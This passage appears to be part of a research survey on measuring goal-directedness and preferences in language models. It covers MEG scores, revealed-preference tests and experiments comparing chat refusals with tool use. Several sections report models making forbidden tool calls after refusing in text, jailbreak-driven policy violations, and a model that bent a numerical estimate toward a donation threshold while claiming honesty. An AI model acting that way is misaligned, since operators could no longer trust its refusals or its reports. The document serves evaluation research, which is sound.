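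The drop at q = 0 is also misleading, since the mouse gives the same advice as before. A tester who wants to score plans that nobody will carry out could change the target to whether the plan would work if someone followed it. The advice affects this target, so the score returns to 0.19. For a real plan, the tester would have to simulate the executor or ask a judge, and the score would depend on how accurate the simulation or judgement was.

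A very small q can also be hard to distinguish from zero. At q = 0.01, good advice leads to the cheese 50.5% of the time and bad advice 49.5%. A tester would need tens of thousands of runs to detect that difference reliably, but the score is 0.19 if q is 0.01 and 0 if q is zero.

The calculation assumes that the mouse advises equally well whatever q is. A language model might plan less carefully if the prompt suggests that nobody will use the plan. If its advice were then correct only 60% of the time, the score would fall to about 0.02. That drop would reflect a real change in behaviour, which is the sort of mode gap that a comparison should look for.

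### Comparing a language model with an optimal policy

MEG is hard to compute for a language model working on an open-ended task, so researchers have used simpler comparisons. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid navigation task. At each step, the model saw the whole grid as text and replied with one move. The prompt asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers found the shortest paths with a standard search algorithm and counted how often the model's move lay on one.

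On average, 97.3% of moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. With no walls the figure was 100%, and in grids as dense as mazes it was 66.6%. A random move is also less likely to be optimal in a maze, where usually only one of the four moves is optimal, than in an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, where two are. Rescaling accuracy so that chance counts as 0 and perfect play as 1 leaves the open grids at 1 and lowers the mazes to about 0.55, a larger drop than in the raw figures.

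Harder grids demand more skill. The researchers also set the model's reasoning effort to low, because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning on large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces).

To change the grids without making them harder, the researchers mirrored them, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the goal rather than following a habit such as favouring moves to the right. A similar check could help with planning, because a model that plans towards a goal should write equally good plans for a grid and its mirror image.

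The model was less robust to objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that training on text about games, where keys usually matter, was competing with the instruction in the prompt.

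Accuracy against an optimal policy barely reflects the effect of a useless key on the model's behaviour. With the key in the grid, 97.2% of moves were optimal and the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. Accuracy also treats a detour towards the key the same as a move into a wall, although only the detour suggests a competing goal. In another grid with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Accuracy doesn't count choosing that path as an error.

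Predictive scoring could detect the preference for keys. If we treat the fork as one choice between two paths, the goal alone predicts each path half the time and gains nothing. A goal that includes a slight preference for keys predicts the 67.3% and gains about 0.06, which is small but would add up over many runs. It would also be worth checking whether the preference is as strong when the model writes out a whole route in advance as when it moves one step at a time.

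Fully visible grids suit this check because a planner can foresee everything that happens during the walk. In most work given to agents, however, acting reveals new information. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent came near them, but GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, also backtracked and headed for known dead ends. The researchers could no longer tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness, and left this version for later work.

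Several of the same researchers have since moved closer to MEG's approach. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,194 moves by GPT-OSS-20B in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door. They used the model's internal features to estimate how much it seemed to value each position, instead of assuming that it was trying to reach the goal. They assumed that it chose moves by the same exponential rule as the mouse. The estimated values correctly predicted 29.2% of held-out moves when the model had to move before reasoning, and 45.2% after it had reasoned. Random guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time.

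The same checkpoint was therefore much more predictable in one condition than in the other, depending on whether it could reason first. A comparison of acting and planning would have to allow the same reasoning in both. The figures only roughly measure how goal-directed the model was, because the method looks just one move ahead. The researchers also fitted the same kind of model to optimal moves and found much more structure, so the low figures probably reflect the agent's behaviour as well as the method.

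### The observer's choices

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system, and an observer has to choose both the model and the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Similarly, the goal of the date repair could be to make the failing test pass, to make all twelve pass, or to count days correctly in every year. A model that added a special case for the one failing date would score well on the first goal and badly on the third.

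Some of their counterexamples are less damaging to MEG. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards things outside its influence. MEG gives the mouse zero, its lowest score. They correctly reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. The same applies to the adviser whom nobody follows. A planner that scores zero because its plan had no effect may still have written the plan to achieve the goal.

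Their example with two mice is a harder problem. Each mouse decides what to do partly by watching the other and guessing its decision. MEG models one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that modelling mutual influence quickly becomes too complex to compute. The same problem can arise between a planner and its user. The user may follow only plans that look trustworthy, and the planner may write with that in mind, so q depends on the plan. A scripted executor with fixed rules would avoid the problem but would be less like a real user.

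*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point without reference to MEG. It argues that any measurement of agency depends on prior choices, including where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° seems to want the room at 20°. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds a problem specific to language models. We can guess what an animal wants, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A planner that leaves out the step "run the tests" may not care about the result, or it may expect the executor to run them anyway.

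MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG is highly dependent on the choice of variables, and say that we should treat it as a measure of the evidence those variables provide. A low score may mean only that the tester failed to measure what the system was pursuing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this dependence as an advantage, arguing that naming the candidate goals makes the interpretation explicit. On this account, even a high score shows only that behaviour fits some objective, not that the objective is the system's own.

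Dennett had already answered part of the objection. He accepted that we are free to decide whether to treat something as an agent, but held that the facts about how well this works are "perfectly objective". Likewise, two testers who agree on the goal, the decisions and the environment should get the same MEG score, apart from sampling error. Rajcic and Søgaard still allow such measures, but ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions fit.

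When comparing interfaces, the boundary assumption needs the most care. With q = 0.5, a tester who scores the mouse's advice reports 0.19, and a tester who scores the executor's move reports 0.05. Both calculations are correct. An acting mouse with the same 80% reliability scores 0.19, so the first tester would find no gap between modes and the second would find a gap of 0.14, even though the mouse behaves the same way for both testers.

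## Revealed-preference tests and whether they predict effort

The GD score and MEG usually start from a goal that the tester has named. Revealed-preference tests, which economists developed to study consumers, instead start from choices and determine whether a single set of preferences could explain them. A tester could collect choices from one checkpoint while it acts and while it plans, then check whether the same preferences fit both sets. But these tests only show what a model picks, and a model that consistently picks an outcome may not put effort into achieving it. Several recent experiments have looked for a link between choices and effort, with conflicting results.

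### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose a model repairing the date program has 10 credits to spend on two kinds of check, test runs and code reviews. When a test run costs 1 credit and a review costs 2, it buys 2 test runs and 4 reviews, written (2, 4). When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 test runs and 2 reviews, or (4, 2). Each purchase uses the whole budget.

At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 credits, leaving 2 for more checks. The model chose (2, 4) instead, so it seems to prefer (2, 4). At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 credits, but the model chose (4, 2). If more checks are always better than fewer, no fixed preferences can produce both choices.

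The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out conflicts of this kind. In decision i, the chooser faces prices pᵢ and picks bundle xᵢ. This directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if xⱼ cost no more at those prices, that is, if pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ pᵢ · xᵢ. Choices that reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveal one for A over C. The axiom holds if a chooser who has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of such choices, never picks B when A would have cost strictly less.

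Afriat's theorem connects the axiom to goals, because a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*). "Well-behaved" means that the function is continuous, more of a good always adds utility, and extra units never add more than earlier ones did.

Real choosers make small mistakes, so economists also measure how badly a set of choices fails the test. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) uses a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost at most e times what the chooser spent. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defines the index as the upper limit of the values of e at which no conflict remains. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget. Both comparisons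 count and the conflict remains when e is 0.8 or higher, but neither counts below 0.8, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the model could have satisfied its own preferences equally well with a fifth less money.

The index can be 1 even when the model's choices violate the axiom. Suppose the model had bought 3⅓ of each check at the second prices. That bundle costs exactly 10 credits at the first prices, so the choice of (2, 4) there reveals a preference for (2, 4) over it. At the second prices, (2, 4) costs only 8, so the model's choice there reveals the opposite preference and the axiom fails. But tightening the budget by any amount removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes using these tests to evaluate and train language models, points out this weakness. A tester should therefore report both the index and whether the axiom holds.

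### Pooling choices from acting and planning

Suppose that the model bought (2, 4) while acting, and in a planning session wrote a plan that called for (4, 2). A single choice can't violate GARP, so each interface passes the test alone. The pooled choices fail, with an index of 0.8. In a real test, each interface would supply many choices. If the acting choices and the planning choices each satisfy GARP but the pooled choices don't, then some utility function explains each set, but no single one explains both. The tester doesn't have to name a goal or find an executor, because the plan specifies how to spend the credits. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a language model.

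Passing the test on a small set of choices can mean very little, because a model with no preferences would usually pass too. Suppose a model divides its 10 credits at random, with every split equally likely. Its first choice is affordable at the second prices only if it includes at most 3⅓ of the 10 test runs it could have bought, which happens a third of the time. Its second choice is affordable at the first prices equally often. The choices conflict only when both are affordable, which happens one time in nine. Chen and colleagues used 25 budgets with randomly generated prices, and 99.9% of their simulated random choosers violated the axiom.

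The pooled set also has more chances to fail than either half because it is larger. Most models choose with some randomness, so a model that made 50 choices while acting might contradict itself across two sets of 25 even if neither set contained a conflict. The tester therefore needs a control that pools two sets from the same interface. Only a failure rate above the control's is evidence of a difference between interfaces.

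The budgets also have to cross, as they do in the example. A model that spends the same budget at the same prices in two different ways hasn't violated GARP, because it might be indifferent between the two bundles. Conflicts appear only when each choice would have been affordable at the other's prices, or when a longer chain of choices links them.

The wording of the prices matters too. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, to divide 100 points between two goods in four domains: risky assets, payments now or later, payments to itself or another person, and food. The model went through the 25 budgets 100 times in each domain. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no violation, and the average index was at least 0.997, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same version of the task.

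The researchers then kept the budgets the same but expressed prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The average index fell to about 0.9 in three domains and to 0.70 for payments to itself or another person. In the payment domain, the model tended to buy more of whatever cost more, like the model in the example. Asking it to pick from 11 listed options instead of naming amounts also lowered the index, to between 0.78 and 0.91.

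GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current models may handle the change in wording easily. The result still matters for the pooled test because an acting interface might give prices in a tool description and take orders through a tool call, while a planning interface would probably use ordinary sentences for both. The pooled choices could then fail the test because of the format, so both interfaces should present the same prices in the same words.

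### Coherent choices and fitted utilities

A model can pass these tests without trying to achieve anything. If it always spends half its credits on test runs and half on reviews, its choices satisfy GARP at any prices, because they maximise the product of the two quantities. They would satisfy it even if reviews never found a bug in the date program. The model could also buy the checks and ignore their results. Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 gave the first of the two goods a weight between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four domains. That could reflect real preferences, or just a habit of treating any two goods alike.

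In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) use a method that needs no budget. They describe two states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and ask the model which it would prefer. The model has to answer "A" or "B". They repeat the question with the options swapped to estimate the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they query only a sample, chosen to be as informative as possible.

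They then fit a utility to each outcome. Because models don't always answer the same way, the method treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks x over y when the draw for x is higher, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If x has a mean of 1 and y a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The researchers fit the means and variances to some of the choices and check how well they predict the rest.

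Mazeika and colleagues applied this to 23 models and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better, and circular preferences, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% for the largest. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. From this and other tests, the researchers conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense and increasingly use them to guide decisions.

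There is good evidence that models choose coherently, but much weaker evidence that they pursue goals. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated preferences, because it asks the model directly what it prefers. Answering "A" takes no more work than answering "B", and neither answer brings about the outcome. Naming a painting takes just as little work. A model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and make no effort to achieve the ones it ranks highest.

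### From one kind of choice to another

Before asking whether preferences predict effort, we can ask whether they predict other choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their decisions in particular situations. It paired each of 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, with several scenarios that forced a choice. The probability of choosing in line with a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed its answer completely.

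Some of this gap probably comes from the questions. One general question asks whether people put attractiveness ahead of money when choosing a partner, but the matching scenarios ask the model to play a character and say which of two people it likes. A consistent model could answer these differently. Another general question asks whether models should avoid gender stereotypes, but the matching scenario asks whether a nurse who has just walked in is "she" or "he". The format allows no neutral answer, so a model that holds the principle must either follow the stereotype or reverse it.

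Medical decisions allow a tighter comparison. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patient information and asked them to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. From the decisions and probabilities, they worked out how heavily the model seemed to penalize a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral.

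Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness is 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. At 60%, diagnosing has an expected penalty of 0.4 and is the best choice. The researchers worked backwards from the model's decisions to find the penalties that best explained them.

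The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of decisions across the four model settings, which included GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning. The costs the models reported when asked directly matched only 24% to 58%. The fitted costs did better partly because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some domains. A very low deferral cost predicts that pattern, but we learn little else from it.

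Yamin and colleagues also found that the fitted costs changed when they added a probability to the prompt, even when it was the model's own earlier estimate. The models then deferred less, as if the cost of deferral had risen. This could matter for planning because plans often state estimates before making a recommendation. If writing down an estimate changes the preferences that a model's choices reveal, that alone could make the same model appear to have different preferences when planning and when acting.

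Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, with behaviour in three games. In one game, two players each receive 10 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. Each token returns less than one token to the player who contributes it, but more than one to the two players together. The study used three open-weight models, 24 sets of instructions about what to value, and a scripted partner whose rule the model knew. Preferences fitted to the tests did not consistently predict play, but models of behaviour fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the other two.

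Abels and colleagues' method separates a model's preferences from how well it acts on them. A low contribution might mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's payoff, or that it looks only one round ahead. The method therefore fits preferences together with five other quantities: how reliably the model picks the better option, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how much it repeats itself and how often it chooses at random. A tester comparing interfaces could let these five differ between acting and planning and check whether one set of preferences fits both. Unlike the pooled GARP test, this would allow for a model that has the same preferences in both interfaces but looks less far ahead in one.

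### Preferred rewards and quality of work

The most direct test of whether preferences motivate a model is to offer it something it prefers and see if it works harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities for each model over outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, animals saved and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

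They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposal summaries, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prompts, and the researchers left out ties. If preferences worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time.

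They won 51.2% of 8,400 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The same models did respond to other changes in the prompt, as the table shows. Each row gives the share of comparisons won by entries written with the first prompt.

| Prompts compared | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations | Overall |
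|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The models wrote better than usual when given the plea, so the null result doesn't mean they were already at their limit. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, they had unused capability. The judges may have been partly rewarding length, since the plea made incident reports about 66 words longer and longer reports tended to win. Preferred outcomes added fewer than 2 words, so they didn't produce even this superficial sign of effort.

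Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the rewards were too small to matter. Larger gaps in utility between the two outcomes didn't produce a larger advantage, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The researchers did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

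*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) found a similar split between choice and effort. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked five leading models, which they did not name, to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The advice closely matched the models' preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they preferred less.

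The models' preferences did not consistently predict their effort. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no reliable effect. The differences were under 1 percentage point. For one of the models with the expected pattern, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

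Slama and colleagues also gave the same models tools, including a command line and web search, and set them general research tasks and cybersecurity challenges. They compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite and found no significant difference. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing a text-only setting with an acting one, but the tasks were different, and the researchers warn that they could have missed small effects. On the general tasks, they had 1,325 runs per model for each group of recipients. Even if every run were independent and the model succeeded about half the time, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 percentage points or more, and the effects on the reading questions were much smaller.

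### Persistence for a preferred recipient

An experiment with a broken tool suggests the opposite. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated Bitcoin wallet and asked them to send 0.01 BTC to a named recipient. The transfer tool always returned an error, usually with advice to try again. The researchers ran the task 50 times for each recipient and counted how often the model tried before giving up, excluding runs in which it refused the request.

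All three models tried harder for some recipients than for others. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between this rating and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini tried most often when the prompt let them choose the recipient, even though the same recipients also appeared as fixed targets. In 68% of those runs, Gemini kept trying until the researchers stopped it after 300 turns.

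This looks like the link that Zhou and Ackerman failed to find, but the evidence for it is limited. Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and each correlation rests on only about 15 recipients. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval around Gemini's correlation of 0.42 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so that result could be chance. Claude's interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so some link is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

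Counting attempts has the same problems as other persistence measures. A model that retries 149 times may be caught in a loop, and stopping early can be the better behaviour. In one published run, Claude tried three times to send money to an animal charity, waiting 30 and then 60 seconds between attempts. It then told the user that no funds had left the wallet and asked whether to keep trying, and most users would probably want it to ask.

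The models may also have held back for recipients they disliked, rather than trying harder for those they liked. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Chinese Communist Party in 16 of 50 runs, and the correlation uses only the other 34. A model that is close to refusing may carry out the request but give up after the first error. This would fit Zhou and Ackerman's study, in which harmful causes made the writing worse even after the researchers removed open refusals.

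### What models report about themselves

Other studies link effort or choice to what models say about themselves. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between models' ratings of their own motivation and their judged performance, which account for only 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. These correlations also don't show that motivation improved the work, since a model may report more motivation for tasks it is already good at.

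In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let models move around a virtual environment with four rooms, each with a different kind of content. They compared where the models went with the preferences the models had stated, and tested the effect of adding costs and rewards. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably overall, though more for some models and conditions than for others. The costs make this closer to a budget test than a choice between "A" and "B", because the model has to give something up to follow its preference. But the test still measures where a model chooses to go, and a model can enter a room without making much effort once inside.

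### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate choice from effort. In Slama and colleagues' study, preferences predicted advice almost perfectly and movement between rooms fairly well. In both cases, the behaviour was a choice between the same kinds of thing the models had ranked. For example, which recipient a model prefers is nearly the same question as which recipient a user should support. In Gu and colleagues' study, the general principles were much less similar to the scenarios, and the link was weaker. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that broad personality traits predict specific behaviour weakly even in people, so a weak link between a model's personality test results and its behaviour may come from poorly matched questions and contexts.

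The conflict over effort is harder to resolve. One difference between the experiments is how directly the model's behaviour affects the outcome. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions that an estimate below 40 million will send money to a good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions several times, insisting it was being honest, until it reached 36 million. The model could secure the donation by changing a number. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, better writing would only have improved a model's chances against unknown rivals, so it had less reason to expect extra work to affect the outcome.

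The outcomes also differed. The good and bad causes in the giraffe bet, like the harmful causes in the competition, involve moral judgements that developers train into models. The utility rankings mostly compared good outcomes, such as saving people in one country or another. Models may respond to a clear difference between good and bad but ignore finer preferences, even though those preferences are consistent enough to predict 94% of their choices. Persistence may have varied in the Bitcoin transfers because some recipients were controversial.

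The measures of effort may also differ in sensitivity. A model needs only one short tool call to attempt a transfer again, and the number of attempts can rise from three to a hundred. Writing a better essay requires many small improvements that a judge has to notice. A weak motive might show up in the number of transfer attempts but not in the quality of the essay.

For comparing acting with planning, the most important difference between these studies is the interface. Betley and colleagues measured persistence with tools, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's models only wrote text. Both results could hold if preferences affect effort when a model acts but not when it writes, which would be a mode gap. Slama and colleagues' tests with tools found no effect of preferences on effort, but they were too small to rule one out. Zhou and Ackerman tested none of the three models in the Bitcoin experiment,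 so the results could also differ because of the models. A tester could separate these explanations by asking one checkpoint to attempt the failing transfer and, in another session, to write instructions for someone else to carry it out. The tester could then check whether the number of retries recommended in the instructions varies with the recipient of the transfer, as the number of the model's own attempts does.

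## Experiments that give one model the same request with and without tools

Safety researchers have given models the same request with and without tools, but they measured whether a model follows rules, not how strongly it pursues a goal. Typically, a model receives a harmful request in ordinary chat and then again with tools that could carry it out, and the researchers compare its refusals with its tool calls. These are the closest published experiments to a comparison of planning with acting, and each pairs the two conditions differently.

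### Refusing and acting in the same run

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in simulated workplaces such as a drug company, a bank and a school. In every run, the model had a few mock tools and was asked for something the workplace's rules forbade. Most requests used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Software checked each tool call against a fixed list of forbidden actions and searched the model's final message for a refusal.

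The researchers call a run a GAP when the model refuses in text but also makes a forbidden call. They found 219 such runs out of about 4,500, or about 5%, even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of those, or 79%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 7%.

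The models had tools in every run, so the study can't show how any of them would have answered in a text-only setting. It compares a model's tool calls with its last message in the same run. Because the last message comes after all the tool calls, the comparison is harder to interpret. A model could have made a call, seen that the data were private and then declined to pass them on. In 167 of the 219 cases the model made exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but a model that declined after seeing the data would also stop after one.

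Models also differed in how often they used tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time, so most of Claude's advantage came from using tools less. Low tool use could also distort a test of goal pursuit by making a cautious model look unmotivated.

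One published piece of Claude's reasoning suggests why a model might act against its own judgement. Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practice, but then went ahead because it reasoned that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper. A planner might likewise assume that a reviewer will catch any problems, and so take less care over its plan. Researchers comparing interfaces could test this guess by telling the planner that nobody will review its plan.

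### Adding a text-only condition

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank whose policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned ways of getting around the cap. The prompts came in five groups of 50. One was a plain baseline, and the others added ambiguity, arithmetic, a claim of authority or an emergency. Under the same policy, each model received every prompt once without tools, once with a transfer tool and software that blocked forbidden transfers, and once with the tool and software that let them through, for a total of 1,500 runs.

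The table gives the share of runs in which each model broke the policy.

| Prompts | Llama, text-only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text-only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama behaved very differently with and without tools, though the prompts and policy were the same in both conditions. Mistral's results are more mixed than the abstract suggests. Yu and colleagues write in the abstract that both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral broke the policy in up to 18% of text-only replies. With the emergency prompts, it broke the policy equally often with and without tools.

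The larger problem is that the two conditions score different things. With tools, a violation is a forbidden transfer that the model attempts or completes, while in text it is advice that goes against the policy. A model with no transfer tool can't move money, so "I cannot transfer $2,000" is true whatever the model would do with the tool. This may explain part of Llama's perfect record in text. For a closer match, the experiment could ask the text-only model to write the exact transfer order for a clerk to enter, then apply the same automatic check to that order. The text-only condition would then be a planning interface with the clerk as executor.

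Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs with the arithmetic prompts but completed them in only 41%. They conclude that tests that measure only outcomes underestimate the risk. The 41% may result from how they counted, because the 100 runs appear to combine 50 in which the software blocked forbidden transfers and 50 in which it let them through. If Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of each set, 41 would go through and 41 would be blocked, with no difference in the model's behaviour. Their general point still holds, because a blocked attempt is as much evidence of a model's tendencies as a successful one.

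### Counting refusals that do not carry over

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request comes in three versions: ordinary chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus a more insistent or jailbreak-style prompt. They tested each of five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the model refused in its text, and software checked the model's tool calls against 20 rules. The researchers recorded the calls but did not execute them.

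Their main measure, conditioned divergence, looks only at requests that the model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Suppose a model receives ten harmful requests and refuses eight of them in chat. With tools, it makes unsafe calls on five of the ten, including three that it refused in chat. Its conditioned divergence is 3/8, or 37.5%. The plain rate of unsafe calls is 50%, but that includes two requests that the model did not refuse in chat.

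With ordinary tool prompts, the conditioned divergence rate ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. More insistent prompts raised Qwen's rate to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, but did not raise the rates of the other three models. Llama 3.1 70B, by far the largest of the five, was in the middle of the range at 23%.

The measure leaves out the opposite change, where a model doesn't refuse in chat but makes no unsafe call when it has tools. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but we can calculate it from their published rates. The table gives the counts for the 384 harmful requests with ordinary tool prompts.

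| Model | Refused in chat | Of these, unsafe call with tools | Did not refuse in chat | Of these, no unsafe call with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 150 (52%) | 95 | 36 (38%) |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 48 (29%) | 217 | 129 (59%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 67 (23%) | 92 | 48 (52%) |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 25 (10%) | 128 | 110 (86%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 32 (13%) | 141 | 107 (76%) |

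For Mistral, Command R and Gemma, changes in the safer direction were much more common than changes in the unsafe one. These changes don't show that tools made the models safer, because a run without an unsafe call may be one in which the model never used a tool, and it could still have given harmful help in text. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Still, the table shows that we can't tell from conditioned divergence alone whether a model behaves worse with tools overall.

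Some divergence would appear even if tools made no difference, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. For example, a model that refused each harmful request with 75% probability, with or without tools, would make unsafe calls on about a quarter of the requests it had refused in chat. A second set of chat runs would measure this background rate, but the study doesn't report one. The refusals were not entirely random, however, since every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on the others. The rates were 23% and 48% for Llama, and 52% and 62% for Qwen.

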